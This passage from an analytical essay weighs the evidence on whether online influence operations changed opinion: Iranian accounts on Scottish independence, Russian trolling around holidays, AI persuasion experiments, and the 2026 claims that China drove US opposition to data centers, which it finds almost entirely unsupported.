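The two studies make it unlikely that the agency's tweets greatly changed the views of the people who saw them, but they can't rule out small effects that add up. If the tweets had changed the vote of one in every thousand of those 32 million potentially exposed Americans, neither study could have detected those 32,000 changed votes. The results also may not apply to the supermarket, since most customers probably hold weaker opinions about a grocery chain than strong Republicans held about Trump.

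### When Iran went offline

Researchers can't ethically run a fake campaign on half of a country's voters and compare them with the other half. But sometimes an outside event stops the fake accounts from posting, which creates a natural experiment. If real people post less or think differently during that time, and nothing else changed, the accounts probably had an effect.

*What's Hiding Under the Kilt?* (Linvill and Warren, 2024) attributed more than 80 X accounts promoting Scottish independence to Iran. In June 2025, Iran's internet connections collapsed after Israeli and US strikes. The UK Defence Journal was following a small sample of suspicious pro-independence accounts, and all of them stopped posting during the blackout and resumed afterwards. X later released data linking the accounts to Iran's version of the App Store, although they had been connecting through VPNs in Europe.

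The second silence came in January 2026. The Iranian government shut off the internet on January 8 amid widespread protests (Prakash, 2026, *Iran’s internet shutdown signals a new stage of digital isolation*). In the days before, an account called "jake" had claimed that security services had detained a BBC presenter who resigned on air, and another called "fiona" had claimed that London was planning to divert water from the River Tweed. The UK Defence Journal found no evidence for either claim and reported that both accounts went quiet within hours of the shutdown.

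An account's silence during a blackout is stronger evidence if investigators picked out the account beforehand. If 5,000 genuine users each have a 2% chance of taking a break from X during a two-week blackout, about 100 will fall silent by coincidence, and anyone who searches for silent accounts afterwards will find them. The January shutdown was a fairer test because people were already watching the accounts involved. If those accounts belonged to unconnected people in Scotland, they would be very unlikely to fall silent together again.

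An account that keeps posting during an Iranian internet shutdown could still be run from Iran. ASL19's *Internet Shutdown For The Many, Access For The Few* (2026) describes networks of "whitelisted" accounts that kept posting on X while most Iranians were offline. If an account does go silent, we still can't tell from this who in Iran employed its operators. In March 2026 the Clemson Media Forensics Hub (2026) attributed at least 62 accounts, some posing as Scottish, English or Irish users, to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. According to Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien (2026), such accounts built a following by posting about Scottish landscapes and criticising the British government before switching to pro-Iranian messages.

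The shutdowns therefore helped locate the operators but gave no measure of their effect on anyone else. Cyabra's claim that 26% of the profiles discussing independence were fake doesn't either. *Iranian bots behind thousands of Scottish independence posts* (Villegas, 2025) reports a sample of just over 5,000 pro-independence users, so the figure covers one side of the debate on one platform. It also depends on how Cyabra identifies fakes. Even if the figure were exactly right, support for independence among Scottish voters could have been the same without the fake accounts.

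A researcher could look for an effect by counting how often genuine independence supporters posted before, during and after each shutdown. Discussion of Welsh independence might serve as a comparison if nobody in Iran was involved in it. The June shutdown would be harder to interpret because people also had a war involving Iran to talk about. If genuine supporters kept posting as usual, that would be evidence that the accounts hadn't been prompting many of their posts from day to day. It would be weaker evidence about whether the accounts had helped form their opinions over the previous year.

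### Russian holidays and the betting markets

Almond, Du and Vogel (2022), in *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds*, found that the Internet Research Agency's English-language output fell by 35% on Russian public holidays such as Victory Day (May 9). They excluded New Year's Day because it is also a holiday in the United States. This supports Twitter's conclusion that people in Russia ran the accounts, since American activists would have no reason to tweet less on Russian holidays.

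The researchers then looked for effects in the United States. On 15 Russian holidays between November 2014 and November 2016, the Republicans' implied chance of winning the presidency on the betting site PredictIt was about 0.9 percentage points lower than expected, and the Democrats' was about one point higher. A second betting market showed a similar pattern. If the effect grew in proportion to the number of troll posts, stopping the posts completely would have moved the odds by around three points.

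Almond and colleagues choose not to rely on that last calculation. The agency probably also posted less on Facebook and Instagram on holidays, and Twitter may have missed some of its accounts. The change in the odds could therefore partly reflect posts they didn't count.

This design addresses both who ran the accounts and whether they affected anybody else, but it measures a betting price, not voters' opinions. Traders could have reacted to a quieter day on Twitter even if no voter had. It is also a little strange that traders would react repeatedly, because a one-day pause in trolling should barely affect who wins an election months later. A general measure of the mood of English-language tweets didn't change detectably on the holidays.

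The study also covers only fifteen holidays, so one unrelated event could distort the average. Russia Day in 2016, for instance, fell on the date of the mass shooting at a nightclub in Orlando. An event that moved the odds by seven points on one holiday would produce about half of the average effect. The statistical tests allow for variation between holidays, and the result holds up, but I would want to see the pattern in another election before relying heavily on it.

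The same team detected no effect on the odds for the 2020 election, but it had only eight holidays to study, all very early in the campaign.

### Twitter's technical changes

Changes to the platform can also disable accounts. From November 2022, shortly after Elon Musk bought Twitter, outages and new restrictions disrupted the interface that outside software, including many bots, used to connect to the site. In a preliminary draft, *Social media bots influence political news coverage*, Singh (2024) used the disruption to study 382 members of Congress.

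Singh first ran Botometer on a sample of the accounts that had liked or retweeted each politician around the 2022 midterm elections. It classed 11% of them as bots on average. After the disruption, politicians with more bot activity lost followers relative to the others on Twitter, but not on Instagram. Singh estimates that a politician with 20% bots also appeared in 1.55 fewer online articles a day, compared with 0.32 fewer for one with 6%. The average politician appeared in about five a day. The decline in coverage was roughly three times as large on lower-quality news sites as on better ones.

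The disruption began just after an election, and Singh's figures show more bot activity around politicians in close races, who would probably have lost coverage anyway once their races were over. Democrats also had more bot activity than Republicans, and they lost control of the House of Representatives in January 2023, which gave reporters less reason to write about them. Singh adjusts for lasting differences between politicians and for changes that affected all of them equally, but neither adjustment removes a drop specific to close races or to one party. It is still plausible that journalists pay more attention to politicians who look popular online.

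The study doesn't identify who ran the bots, and Singh says there is no evidence that the politicians bought them. It is a valuable attempt to measure an effect on the news media, but it has no data on whether the extra coverage changed what voters thought.

### Whether one group's posts predict another's

Without a convenient shutdown, researchers can study the order in which people post. A Granger test compares two predictions:

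A: ordinary posts now, predicted from earlier ordinary posts

B: ordinary posts now, predicted from earlier ordinary posts and earlier coordinated posts

If B is clearly more accurate, researchers say the coordinated posts "Granger-cause" the ordinary ones. Despite the name, this means only that the coordinated posts help predict the ordinary ones.

Sarhan and Hegelich (2025), in *There was coordinated inauthentic user behavior in the COVID-19 German X-discourse*, applied the test to #nocovid, a hashtag about whether Germany should try to eliminate the virus with strict measures. From 102,147 tweets, they flagged 4,523 users as coordinated. They counted coordinated and other tweets in five-minute blocks and looked for effects 5 to 60 minutes later. The coordinated tweets didn't significantly improve the predictions, with p-values of 0.59 and 0.41.

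Sarhan and Hegelich go too far in saying this rules out the idea that coordination makes news more viral. A one-hour test can't detect someone who reads a post in the morning and complains about it in the evening. The data covered only people who used the hashtag. The coordinated users included people on both sides of the argument and some bots advertising luggage, so the analysis could have missed an effective campaign by one side. The researchers also acknowledge that some of the coordination may have been genuine activism, so the result isn't specifically about fake accounts.

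An investigator can also mistake a shared reaction to news for the campaign's influence. Suppose the supermarket announces a recall at noon. Paid posters who monitor the company post about it by 12:05, and ordinary customers do so by 12:20. The paid posts will predict the customers' posts very well, even if no customer saw them, because the recall caused both. The investigator can reduce this problem by adding the timing of news reports to both predictions. They can also check whether the paid posts predict complaints on a platform where the campaign had no accounts. If so, the news probably explains the pattern.

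A Hawkes model goes further by estimating how many new posts each existing post triggers. Like Crane and Sornette's model of YouTube views, it separates activity with outside causes (the background rate) from activity triggered by earlier posts. A researcher can estimate the triggering separately for each group. Suppose each fake post directly triggers 0.2 real posts, and each real post triggers another 0.5 on average. One hundred fake posts would then lead to

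100 × 0.2 / (1 − 0.5) = 40 real posts

For the director's claim to hold in the original supermarket example, 100 fake complaints had to cause another 900. If customers copied each other as much as in that example, each fake complaint would have to trigger 4.5 real ones directly. An estimate of 0.2 real complaints per fake one would therefore count strongly against the claim.

Hawkes models can also overstate influence when accounts react to the same news. If the researcher assumes a steady background rate and the recall causes a burst of posts, the model will attribute the burst to earlier posts, and the accounts that reacted fastest will appear the most influential.

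Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, reconstruct who reposted from whom and count the ordinary users who reposted directly from coordinated accounts. They divide this count by the most users that the same number of accounts could have reached from the best possible positions. If 20 accounts reached 30 ordinary users but could have reached 300, they score 10%. By this measure, coordinated accounts had limited influence in 49,331 chains of reposts from the 2019 British election. A separate analysis used simulations to study state-backed campaigns. Its results varied widely, and several campaigns were as well placed to spread messages as the most central accounts in their networks. A well-placed account is more likely to be seen, but neither its position nor a repost shows that anyone changed their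 mind.

### What experiments with AI can show

Experiments can measure persuasion directly, and recent ones have found that AI is persuasive. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with AI models. The models changed people's stated views most when they made many factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues found that a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points toward her on a 100-point scale.

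These effects are larger than those of most political advertising, and they come from random assignment, so the conversations really did cause them. But the researchers recruited people, paid for their attention and had them talk to a chatbot. A fake account on social media has to get noticed first. If 10% of customers come across one of its posts and a fifth of those stop to have a similar conversation, an effect of four points becomes an average of

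0.10 × 0.20 × 4 = 0.08 points

across all customers. Other users may also reply with the opposite view, and readers may distrust a stranger. The calculation could go the other way if people saw the same message many times or trusted the account because it appeared to belong to a neighbor.

Researchers at the University of Zurich came closer to real conditions by secretly posting AI-written comments for several months on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Their draft reported that users credited the AI comments with changing their view at several times the usual rate for human comments. The users hadn't consented, and after an outcry in 2025 the researchers decided not to publish the draft. The users had also asked to be persuaded and expected to read the replies, unlike someone scrolling past a complaint about baby food.

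### Journalists, politicians and apparent majorities

People who believe that campaigns matter can reasonably reply to the exposure studies that a campaign may not need to persuade the people who see its posts if it can influence someone with a larger audience. According to Almond and colleagues, who cite *The Washington Post*, Donald Trump Jr., Eric Trump and the campaign adviser Kellyanne Conway all posted material from @TEN_GOP, a likely Russian account. Eady and colleagues' measure would include a retweet of that account, but not a television report about it or a politician's speech repeating its claims.

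The effect of such a report could be large. King, Schneer and White found in randomized experiments that articles in a few small news outlets increased discussion of a subject over a week by about a tenth. If a fake complaint led a newspaper to run a story it would otherwise have ignored, an investigator could reasonably attribute much of the discussion that followed to the campaign. If the paper was already covering the recall and only quoted the complaint, the investigator could attribute very little of the discussion to the campaign. The investigator would need to find out how the reporter came across the story, and emails and drafts might show this.

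Fake accounts may also create a false sense of consensus. Suppose half of the supermarket's customers are satisfied, but they see 50 angry posts for every friendly one. Some may keep quiet because they think they are alone. The sentiment measured in posts would then become more negative even if no one thought worse of the supermarket, and others might eventually turn against it because they see so few people defending it. To test this, a researcher could ask customers what they think of the supermarket and what they believe other customers think. If the campaign changed only the second answer, it would have misled customers about public opinion without yet changing their own views.

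These routes are plausible, but an accuser has to provide evidence for them too. Otherwise, when researchers find no direct effects, anyone could claim that the effects must have been indirect.

Accusations about a campaign can also have effects. Eady and colleagues suggest that the largest effect of Russia's operation may have been to convince Americans that it had worked, which gave them a reason to doubt the election result. The New Arab's *UK says pro-indy Scotland X accounts went silent as Iran cut net* (2026) describes Scotland's independence movement as popular, grassroots and unconnected to the Iranian government. The movement's genuine supporters may now find it harder to convince opponents that they are real.

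## The 2026 claim that China drove opposition to US data centers

Data centers, the large buildings full of computers that run AI and other online services, became much less popular in the United States during 2026. Officials, investors and industry groups soon said that China was stirring up the opposition, so opponents faced the same suspicion as Scotland's independence supporters. Two companies published evidence from their own records, an outside researcher checked some of it, and pollsters were already tracking opinion, so there is some evidence for testing each of the five claims.

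### How far opposition rose

Heatmap, a climate news outlet, has asked registered voters four times whether they would support or oppose a data center near where they live. NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026) reports that the wording never changed.

| Heatmap poll | Opposed |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | 42% |
| February 2026 | 51% |
| May 2026 | 71% |
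| August 2026 | about 75% |

The last poll had 2,045 respondents and a margin of error of 2.3 points, so chance can't explain a 33-point rise. Over the same year, strong support for a local data center fell from 13% to 4%.

Two other pollsters found smaller rises. *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports that opposition to new data centers in people's own area rose from 49% in February and March to 61% in a survey that ran from June 16 to July 19. A quarter of respondents chose the option of neither supporting nor opposing construction. Pew asked about specific effects, and Kennedy's *Americans' views of data centers have turned more negative* (2026) reports that the share of adults who call data centers mostly bad for the quality of life nearby rose from 30% in January to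 49% in August.

Gallup's 71% is probably the most quoted figure, but it can't show a trend because it comes from the company's first poll on the subject, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*. News stories often date it to May, when Gallup released it, but the interviews took place from March 2 to 18. Comparing it with Heatmap's 51% from February gives an apparent rise of 20 points in a month, but Annenberg measured 49% at about the same time as Gallup.

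Annenberg's neutral option probably explains part of that gap. Gallup's question also mentioned AI, but this may not have mattered much. In April, Change Research (2026) asked about data centers with and without mentioning AI. Opposition to building them nationally was 55% with the mention and 51% without it, and the difference was even smaller for local construction.

Because these are polls of the public, the rise is unlikely to be a composition effect. The first of the five claims holds.

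### What the accusers offered

In May 2026 Interior Secretary Doug Burgum told an audience that the opposition to data centers was "not organic and local" and that some of it was "foreign-sourced dark money". The fund manager Gavin Baker said on a podcast that it was "starting to feel or seem like" the Chinese Communist Party might be funding a campaign. Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm*, an NPR story, quoted both men and found little evidence of a coordinated Chinese effort.

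Kevin O'Leary, a Canadian investor and television personality, made the most specific accusation. He was the lead investor in Stratos, a planned 40,000-acre data center in Utah that had drawn large protests. On Fox News he said that his team had looked into IP addresses and found "two cells inside of Utah", which he identified as the nonprofit Alliance for a Better Utah and the political consultancy Elevate Strategies. He claimed that both had Chinese funding and called this "an irrefutable fact", according to 404 Media. Normally only the platforms have their users' IP addresses, and a Utah address wouldn't show who was paying the user.

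Both organizations denied the charge. NPR checked the nonprofit's tax documents and found revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, in line with the previous decade. Those documents predate the fight over Stratos, so they don't rule out a later payment. But O'Leary eventually said he had "no evidence" for his statements, and he now faces a defamation suit over them (Richards, 2026, *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims*).

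O'Leary had also used a graphic from a report by the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a cryptocurrency advocacy group, which described Chinese state media, foreign billionaires and American left-wing groups as working together against data centers. The report's author, Sam Lyman, became suspicious after Senator Bernie Sanders held a public discussion of AI safety with four experts, two of them from China. Lyman called the event "such an obvious psyop". WIRED interviewed both Lyman and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution for *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers*. Chan replied that American and Chinese experts had held high-level talks before. The event was also public and its speakers were named, so it is weak evidence of a covert operation.

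In June, Republican leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee cited the same report when they asked the FBI and White House advisers for a briefing. They said there was "strong evidence" that foreign campaigns linked to China were partly fueling the opposition, according to Scott (2026), in *House Republicans Claim China Is Funding Grassroots Opposition To U.S. Data Centers*. O'Leary's video, the institute's report and the committee's letter are therefore not three independent pieces of evidence. The letter also cited an estimate that opponents had delayed or blocked $45.8 billion of projects in Virginia. That figure measures how successful the opposition was, and it would be the same if every opponent were a local resident.

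Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) lists several posts that industry groups had collected from accounts in South Asia, Africa and Poland. None of the accounts was based in China, and some posts drew on real news, such as reports of failing water pressure near a Meta data center in Georgia. The groups believed China and its proxies were behind many such posts but admitted they couldn't say exactly how many.

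### What OpenAI found

OpenAI had much better evidence because it could see how some of the operators used ChatGPT. Its June 2026 report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, describes a group of accounts that the company had banned. OpenAI called their activity the "Data Center Bandwagon" campaign.

The users wrote prompts in Simplified Chinese asking for English social media comments in which they posed as Americans. They connected through VPNs, since OpenAI doesn't allow access from China. They also asked ChatGPT to write and polish their internal work reports. One report explained how to build believable Facebook personas, keep backup accounts and hide the accounts' coordination from the platform. OpenAI concluded that the users were likely a social media team at a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients.

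The work reports are strong evidence of deception, like the planning documents and leaked emails in other cases, but weaker evidence of who gave the orders. OpenAI didn't name the company or publish the reports in full, and a provincial client is little evidence of a decision by China's leaders. However, the same users asked for insults aimed at a Chinese dissident, which makes a government client more plausible.

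For the American audience, they produced comments and cartoons arguing that data centers were raising ordinary families' electricity bills. Much of this material concerned a capacity auction, in which a grid operator pays power plants to be available when demand is high. A fact-checker might have found few errors in it. Accounts on X that were likely fake posted it with links to genuine news stories and hashtags such as #capacityauction.

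OpenAI found "no evidence of meaningful breakout" beyond the operation's own activity. It placed a second operation, which attacked American tariffs and technology policy, in Category One, the lowest level of spread on the Breakout Scale. Nimmo, who devised that scale and now leads OpenAI's threat investigations, told reporters that the debate already existed and that there were no signs the Chinese operation had succeeded in interfering in it.

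OpenAI can only catch operators who use its products. Its report mentions that China's strategy for covert online operations favors Chinese models running on the operators' own computers, which would leave no trace in OpenAI's records. The report therefore shows that one operation existed, but not how many others there were.

### Two hundred accounts out of 200,000

On August 27, X announced that it had identified about 200,000 suspected Chinese inauthentic accounts, 200 of which (0.1%) had posted in ways that could manipulate "a legitimate debate about American AI and energy policy". Walker (2026) reported this under the headline *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage*, a much stronger claim than X made.

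X did not name the accounts or their operators, or say how many people had seen the posts. DiResta also asked whether the 200 accounts were a campaign dedicated to data centers or part of a much larger spam operation in which data centers were one theme. She noted that politicians were already talking as if all 200,000 accounts had attacked data centers.

Darren Linvill, the Clemson University researcher who had helped trace the Scottish accounts to Iran, searched Clemson's data from suspended X accounts for #capacityauction, a hashtag visible in X's screenshots. TNW's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked* reports that the search returned 90 posts, all from January 2026, and that Linvill identified at least 59 accounts with no engagement. Linvill thought X had probably suspended them before they could gain followers. Some of the posts had already appeared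 in OpenAI's report, so X and OpenAI had found at least partly the same operation.

Linvill concluded, "No real humans saw these posts about data centers." The evidence doesn't quite show that, because people can read a post without liking it or replying. The search also covered only one obscure hashtag, while OpenAI had listed two others, and up to 141 of X's 200 accounts remain unexamined. X could resolve this by publishing the accounts' view counts. Still, posts from new accounts that attracted no likes or replies are very unlikely to have reached many people.

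### January posts and a spring surge

The timing is strong evidence that these accounts did not cause the backlash. Opposition in Heatmap's polls rose 9 points between August 2025 and February 2026, a period that includes the January posts, and another 24 points after February. The 12-point rise that Annenberg measured also came entirely after the posts that Linvill found.

There is no sign that a journalist or politician later picked up the posts, and the numbers are far too small to explain the rise in opposition in Heatmap's polls. If 1,000 different Americans had seen each of the 90 posts and every one of them had turned against data centers, that would be 90,000 people, or about 0.03% of the country's roughly 260 million adults. The rise in the polls is about a thousand times as large.

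Americans were also worried about electricity prices before the operation began. Embold Research's *Internal Energy Poll*, conducted in late August 2025, found that 70% of registered voters were extremely or very concerned about what new data centers would do to energy prices. The question opened with a statement that data centers use a lot of electricity, which may have raised the figure somewhat.

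Pew's results don't fit the posts very well either. The share of Americans who think data centers are mostly bad for home energy costs rose by 12 points between January and August, but the share who think they are mostly bad for quality of life nearby rose by 19. A campaign about electricity bills should have changed views about those bills the most. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) similarly found that people's support depends most on whether they expect a data center to make their community a better or worse place to live.

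Real organizing and news coverage explain the opposition much better than Chinese influence does. By August, Heatmap had counted more than 530 counties and municipalities that had restricted or banned data centers. Texas governor Greg Abbott, who froze construction in the state that month, said China was trying to influence the debate but that he had acted because of what constituents told him. His statement is only limited evidence by itself, because politicians have reason to credit their voters.

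Media coverage probably matters because few people have direct experience of data centers. Fortune (2026) reports that only 8% of Americans know for sure that there is one near their home. Foreign propaganda could influence the others, but so could American newspapers, activists and relatives on Facebook. Evidence that people learned about data centers from the media is therefore about equally likely whether or not China was involved.

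### State media and covert Russian posts

The most substantial case for foreign involvement comes from Alethea, an American company that tracks online threats for clients. Alethea's *All Politics Are Local, Until There's a Foreign Megaphone* (2026) covers January to June and doesn't rely on the operation that OpenAI caught. It counts roughly 700 mentions of data centers in Chinese, Russian and Iranian state media, about four a day, and describes covert Russian activity and foreign-run Facebook pages. It argues that foreign states amplified a real grievance.

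Of this material, about 46 articles from Chinese state media contrasted China's success in building computing facilities with American failure. That is fewer than two a week, and some were in Chinese, for readers in China. State media also publish under their own names. Richards judged that nearly all the examples translated, reposted or reworked American journalism, including thermal footage first broadcast by PBS and reporting by Reuters and *The Wall Street Journal*. Alethea didn't dispute this and replied that foreign actors often don't need to invent falsehoods.

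The report does include invented stories. A Russian operation known as Storm-1516 put a false earthquake warning on an imitation of the technology site TechCrunch, as part of a campaign against a data center in Armenia. The story is good evidence of what the operation is willing to do, but poor evidence that it helped turn Americans against data center construction in Indiana or Utah.

Alethea warned that this kind of activity could lead to "stalled permits, radicalized opposition" and abandoned projects. But when Richards asked about its effects so far, the company said its analysis "does not attempt to measure impact". The 700 mentions are a count of what the outlets published, and nobody has shown how many Americans read them.

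### Facebook pages run for profit

Some foreign-run pages found an audience. Axios describes "Indiana Life", a Facebook account run from Bangladesh that had 44,000 followers and repeatedly posted that data centers would harm the state. A similar page covered Kansas. 404 Media found hundreds of such pages, with names such as "Life in Texas", posting AI-generated pictures of messages against data centers that a farmer had supposedly mowed into a field. Many of the images had thousands of likes.

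404 Media couldn't establish who ran all the pages, but they resemble earlier Facebook pages that used AI-generated images to earn money from advertising and links. One page for fans of the University of Alabama's football team told the true story of a mother and daughter who had refused $26 million for their farm, but set it in Alabama instead of Kentucky. A propagandist could have made that change too, but it makes more sense as an attempt to interest Alabama fans.

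Graphika, which had followed the subject for a year, told WIRED that pages run from Bangladesh may exist only to make money. Apart from these pages and a network of accounts that occasionally mentioned American technology companies, Graphika found no organized foreign campaign. It assessed that Americans were leading the online opposition.

The foreign posts with the clearest evidence of an audience have no established link to China. They probably follow public opinion more than they lead it, since a page that earns money from attention will choose subjects people already care about. The posts may still have hardened some readers' views, and the likes don't rule that out. Some readers weren't fooled, including a commenter on a Kentucky page who pointed out that Facebook posts credited farmers in every state with mowing the same message.

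### Money for activists and influencers

Payments to real people would leave none of these traces, so the allegations about funding need a separate answer.

Masley (2026), in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, reviewed the main reports behind the accusation. The reports describe a billionaire aligned with the Chinese Communist Party who funds American groups, including the antiwar organization CodePink and others whose leaders overlap with the Party for Socialism and Liberation. Some of these groups have recently paid more attention to data centers, and in one or two places they helped many angry residents block a project. Masley thinks the groups' contribution was tiny compared with the local opposition. Several groups named by the Bitcoin Policy Institute denied any Chinese funding or involvement.

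Even if a donor's money reached such a group, the accuser would still have to show that the money paid for work on data centers and that the donor was acting for the Chinese government. Grant agreements or messages could show that. To measure the groups' effect, a researcher could compare towns where they were active with similar towns where they weren't. If opposition rose just as much in both, the groups could hardly have caused the national rise.

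Linvill told NPR that he couldn't rule out China quietly paying influencers or other people to oppose data centers, but he saw no need for it to do so because so many people already opposed them. That is a reasonable guess about motive, though governments sometimes pay for support they would have had anyway. Nobody has published a contract or payment record showing that China did this.

WIRED reported that a group on the other side, backed by technology figures, had paid influencers to make videos presenting China as a technological threat (cited in Capelouto, 2026, *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash*).

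### Weighing the case for foreign influence

It was reasonable to investigate the accusation. China has a motive, since data centers support an industry in which it competes with the United States. FDD's *China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026) also points to a precedent from 2022, when covert accounts posed as Texans to stir up opposition to rare earth processing plants. FDD, a Washington research institute focused on national security, wants the government to sanction the contractors behind such operations. Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department to investigate.

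The precedent makes it more likely that China would try again, and OpenAI's evidence indicates that people working for Chinese government clients did try. Neither gives much reason to think the attempt worked. As DiResta puts it, "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact." It can still make sense to remove or punish an operation that failed, because its next set of accounts may last longer. An official request for an investigation adds no evidence of its own.

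Most of the organizations publishing evidence have something to gain from the accusation. OpenAI needs data centers and was a target of the second operation. Elon Musk owns both X and AI businesses that depend on data centers, and Alethea promotes its research to organizations facing this kind of public opposition. Samuel Woolley, who studies propaganda at the University of Pittsburgh, told Business Insider that every report he had seen on Chinese propaganda about data centers came from a large technology company with a "vested interest" in building them.

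But that interest also makes some of the findings more believable. OpenAI would have benefited from showing that China had turned Americans against data centers, yet it reported almost no authentic engagement. Masley also criticizes the backlash, so a Chinese plot would have been a convenient explanation for him.

Findings published since September have mostly added to the evidence of real opposition. Udinmwen (2026), in *Data center developers face mounting resistance in the U.S*, reported in November that 90% of public comments on data centers across hundreds of local government meetings were negative. People who attend these meetings aren't a random sample, so opposition among the public is surely lower than 90%. But it is much harder to fake a crowd in a council chamber than on X. Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*, from November 23, gives a lower figure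 than Heatmap's 75%, but the surveys are from different pollsters, so the difference doesn't show that opposition has fallen.

### The five claims

| Claim | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Opposition rose | Heatmap, Annenberg and Pew all measured large increases | Very strong |
| Inauthentic accounts took part | OpenAI and X found them in their own records, and Linvill recovered 90 posts | Strong, for a small number of accounts |
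| China ran them | The operators' prompts and work reports point to a Chinese contractor with provincial government clients | Fairly strong for the contractor, weak for orders from national leaders |
| Real people saw the posts | Linvill found at least 59 accounts with no engagement; profit-seeking Facebook pages got thousands of likes but have no known link to China | Very weak for the Chinese accounts |
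| Opposition would not have risen without them | The recovered posts date from January, most of the rise came later, and nobody has shown an effect | Almost none, and the dates point the other way |
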